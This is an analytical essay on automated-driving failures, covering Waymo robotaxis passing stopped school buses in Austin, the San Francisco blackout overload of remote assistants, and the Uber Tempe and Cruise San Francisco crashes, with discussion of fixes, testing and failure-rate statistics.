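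The Austin school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News, and by late November 2025 it had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. Waymo had not stopped, and Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "respectfully declined to stop operating".

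NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company's software already had features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. An August 2025 release, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

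The car had detected the bus and stopped, but it then left because its software ranked another goal above staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Missing examples therefore had little to do with this fault. Waymo reversed the ranking in an update installed between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions and 12 citations, the last on 14 November.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The filing lists the November update as the remedy, and every affected car already had it. The filing therefore describes only one fix, although Koopman counts the update and the recall as two failed fixes.

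### Violations after the fix

The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three violations in Austin after the update was complete, and TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reported at least five. In December, Waymo and the school district spent half a day collecting data on the buses, covering what Waymo called "various light patterns and conditions". If Waymo still needed recordings of bus lights, the conflict between goals was probably not the whole problem.

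The best-documented violation came on 12 January 2026, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. On a clear, dry morning an empty Waymo was heading east when a westbound bus stopped to pick up students:

1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
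2. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus.
4. The assistant answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same.

A Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus, and no one crashed. Two days later, the district reported another Waymo passing a bus on a special-needs route.

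On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix for school bus violations was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny quoted this statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) but could not check it.

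Both statements are weaker than they sound. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the following year contained roughly 35 weeks of school. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the 35, then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 60%. A car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

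### Data, retraining or the human fallback

The records suggest at least three separate faults. A car could drive on because it calculated that it was in the way, which is the fault Waymo repaired. It could fail to detect the signals, which, according to TechCrunch, is how Waymo explained the Atlanta incident, where the bus was partly blocking a driveway. Or a person could give the car the wrong answer. Koopman adds that the recall's explanation can't account for many of the videos, because the cars in them didn't visibly stop or even slow down. Repairing the first fault wouldn't fix the others, which may be why the violations continued.

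A shortage of data explains at most part of the problem, because school buses are common and engineers know about them. Waymo's archive may still have contained few views from awkward angles, such as the one in Atlanta, where the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. Half a day of filming parked or staged buses could help, but no published test shows whether it did.

It is also hard to call this a failure of retraining, because the recall filing doesn't specify whether the update retrained a network or changed a hand-written rule. Koopman suspects that a move to end-to-end learning, in which one network does most of the driving, made the behaviour harder to correct, but labels this as speculation.

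Some of the blame seems better placed on testing before release. According to Waymo, the priority features hadn't caused this problem before the August release. Engineers could have run that release on a few hundred simulated bus stops reconstructed from older recordings, and some of the cars would probably have driven off early. Even a plain replay would be enough, since a stopped bus doesn't react to the car. The filing doesn't describe how Waymo tested the release. It mentions "successful validation" of the November fix, but that validation evidently didn't cover everything that could go wrong near a bus.

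On 12 January the human fallback failed outright. The car had correctly stopped, detected its uncertainty and requested help, but the last of Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance, that the helper's mistakes be rare enough, was not met.

The procedure made that mistake more dangerous than it had to be. A wrong "no" sends a car past children, which is much worse than the minute or so of delay that a wrong "yes" causes the passengers. The car could have waited until the bus left or a second assistant agreed. If each assistant errs independently once in 100 answers, both will err once in 10,000. Two people looking at the same poor picture won't be fully independent, but getting a second opinion takes very little time.

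Waymo could also have avoided the buses. Koopman argues that it should have treated stopped school buses as outside the operational design domain until it had a reliable fix, using published routes and stop times to keep its cars away. Waymo took a similar step after a later fault, keeping its cars off freeways after some had entered construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes that behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, to not recognising the construction zone, or to both, which are much the same weaknesses as with the buses.

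### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, sometimes after requesting confirmation from a remote assistant. The blackout produced so many requests at once that they backed up, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

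No single car had met anything very strange. The fallback failed because Waymo had sized it for requests that arrive independently. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars that each request a minute of help about once an hour, 17 assistants are busy on average. Random peaks above that average are small, so a staff of 30 is enough 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose the power fails, and every car needs help again after five minutes of driving. The 30 assistants can answer 30 requests a minute, so at any moment only 30 × 5 = 150 cars are driving and the other 850 are stopped. A typical car waits 27 minutes for its answer. Doubling the staff would get only 300 cars moving. These figures leave out the cars that get stuck behind other stopped cars.

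The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. With 10,000 cars, the independent peaks even out further, and about 210 assistants are enough on 99.9% of ordinary occasions, or 21 per thousand cars instead of 30. A company that staffs efficiently therefore has less slack per car for a blackout, and in this example only about a tenth of the larger fleet would keep moving.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and reports that the approach worked in smaller outages. A simulation of the whole fleet, including the assistants, could have shown the limit of this approach, which those outages could not. Smith calls the road conditions unusual but foreseeable, and points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for such emergencies.

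Since the blackout, Waymo has been giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Reducing the number of requests to human assistants is more promising than hiring people to answer them. But it also removes a check on the cars' plans, and Waymo's account doesn't include how often assistants had rejected those plans. Another option would be to apply one assistant's answer about an intersection to every car that approaches it in the next few minutes, though a wrong answer would then apply to all of those cars too.

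### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash lists what the system made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
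|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

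The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 30 metres of hard braking. But each time the classification changed, the system treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. Without that history, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a vehicle or bicycle classification lasted long enough for the system to calculate a direction, it predicted that she would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have helped, because the design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

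The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would slow the car gently and sound an alert for the operator. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

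The operator, who was there to take over if the automated system failed, had been watching a programme on a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The car also had a simpler backup, Volvo's own emergency braking, which was standard equipment, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

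More recordings of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but the car could have avoided Herzberg without identifying her. She had been moving steadily towards its lane for several seconds, so a system that kept her earlier positions could have predicted her path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. When Uber ran the new version on the recorded sensor data, it began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The engineers had studied this case more closely than any other, so the test shows that they fixed the mechanism behind this crash, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other cases.

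### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

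The car was designed to pull over after some collisions, which makes sense after a scrape with another car because it clears the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that took part in the investigation Cruise commissioned, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. One camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the system detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The car finally stopped because of a check for abnormal wheel motion, which was unrelated to recognising people.

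The car had already come to a stable stop before it moved again. The decision to pull over rather than stay relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of a person. Under a more cautious rule, if a pedestrian disappeared from view close to the car, the car would stay where it was until somebody had checked. A remote assistant could check, since a stationary car can wait. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a collision.

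Nobody could responsibly collect recordings of people trapped under cars, so simulation was the way to find this fault in advance. Cruise would have had to simulate a collision and keep the simulation running past the car's first stop, because the dragging happened after that.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

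### Mechanisms and frequencies

Investigations like these are good at finding the mechanisms behind failures. Few people would have guessed from a crash table that a car might stop for a school bus and then leave to get out of its way, or that a change of label could erase the record of a pedestrian's movements. Once engineers know about a mechanism, they can look for it in other systems.

The failure rate around school buses is the number of violations divided by the number of encounters. To find this rate, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its vehicles had come across a stopped school bus. The public version of the November 2026 query keeps even the total number of incidents confidential.

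The number of known violations also depends on how closely each district watched for them. Austin has a camera on every bus. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations by Waymo cars, but without knowing how closely Los Angeles was watching, it is impossible to tell whether the cars committed fewer violations there.

Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness. By January 2026, Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and 24 to Waymo. Koopman divides the 24 by the roughly 200 Waymo cars in the city to get a rate of 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers. But a robotaxi drives perhaps three to five times as far as a private car, so the twelvefold gap shrinks to between 2.4-fold and fourfold per mile.

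The district also reports that 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. Koopman concludes from this that people are easier to train than robotaxis, but the figure isn't evidence that the fines taught drivers anything. If about 1% of drivers get caught, a repeat rate of 2% is above average.

A single crash gives very little information about how often such crashes happen. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver at the time. For one event in 5 million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles.
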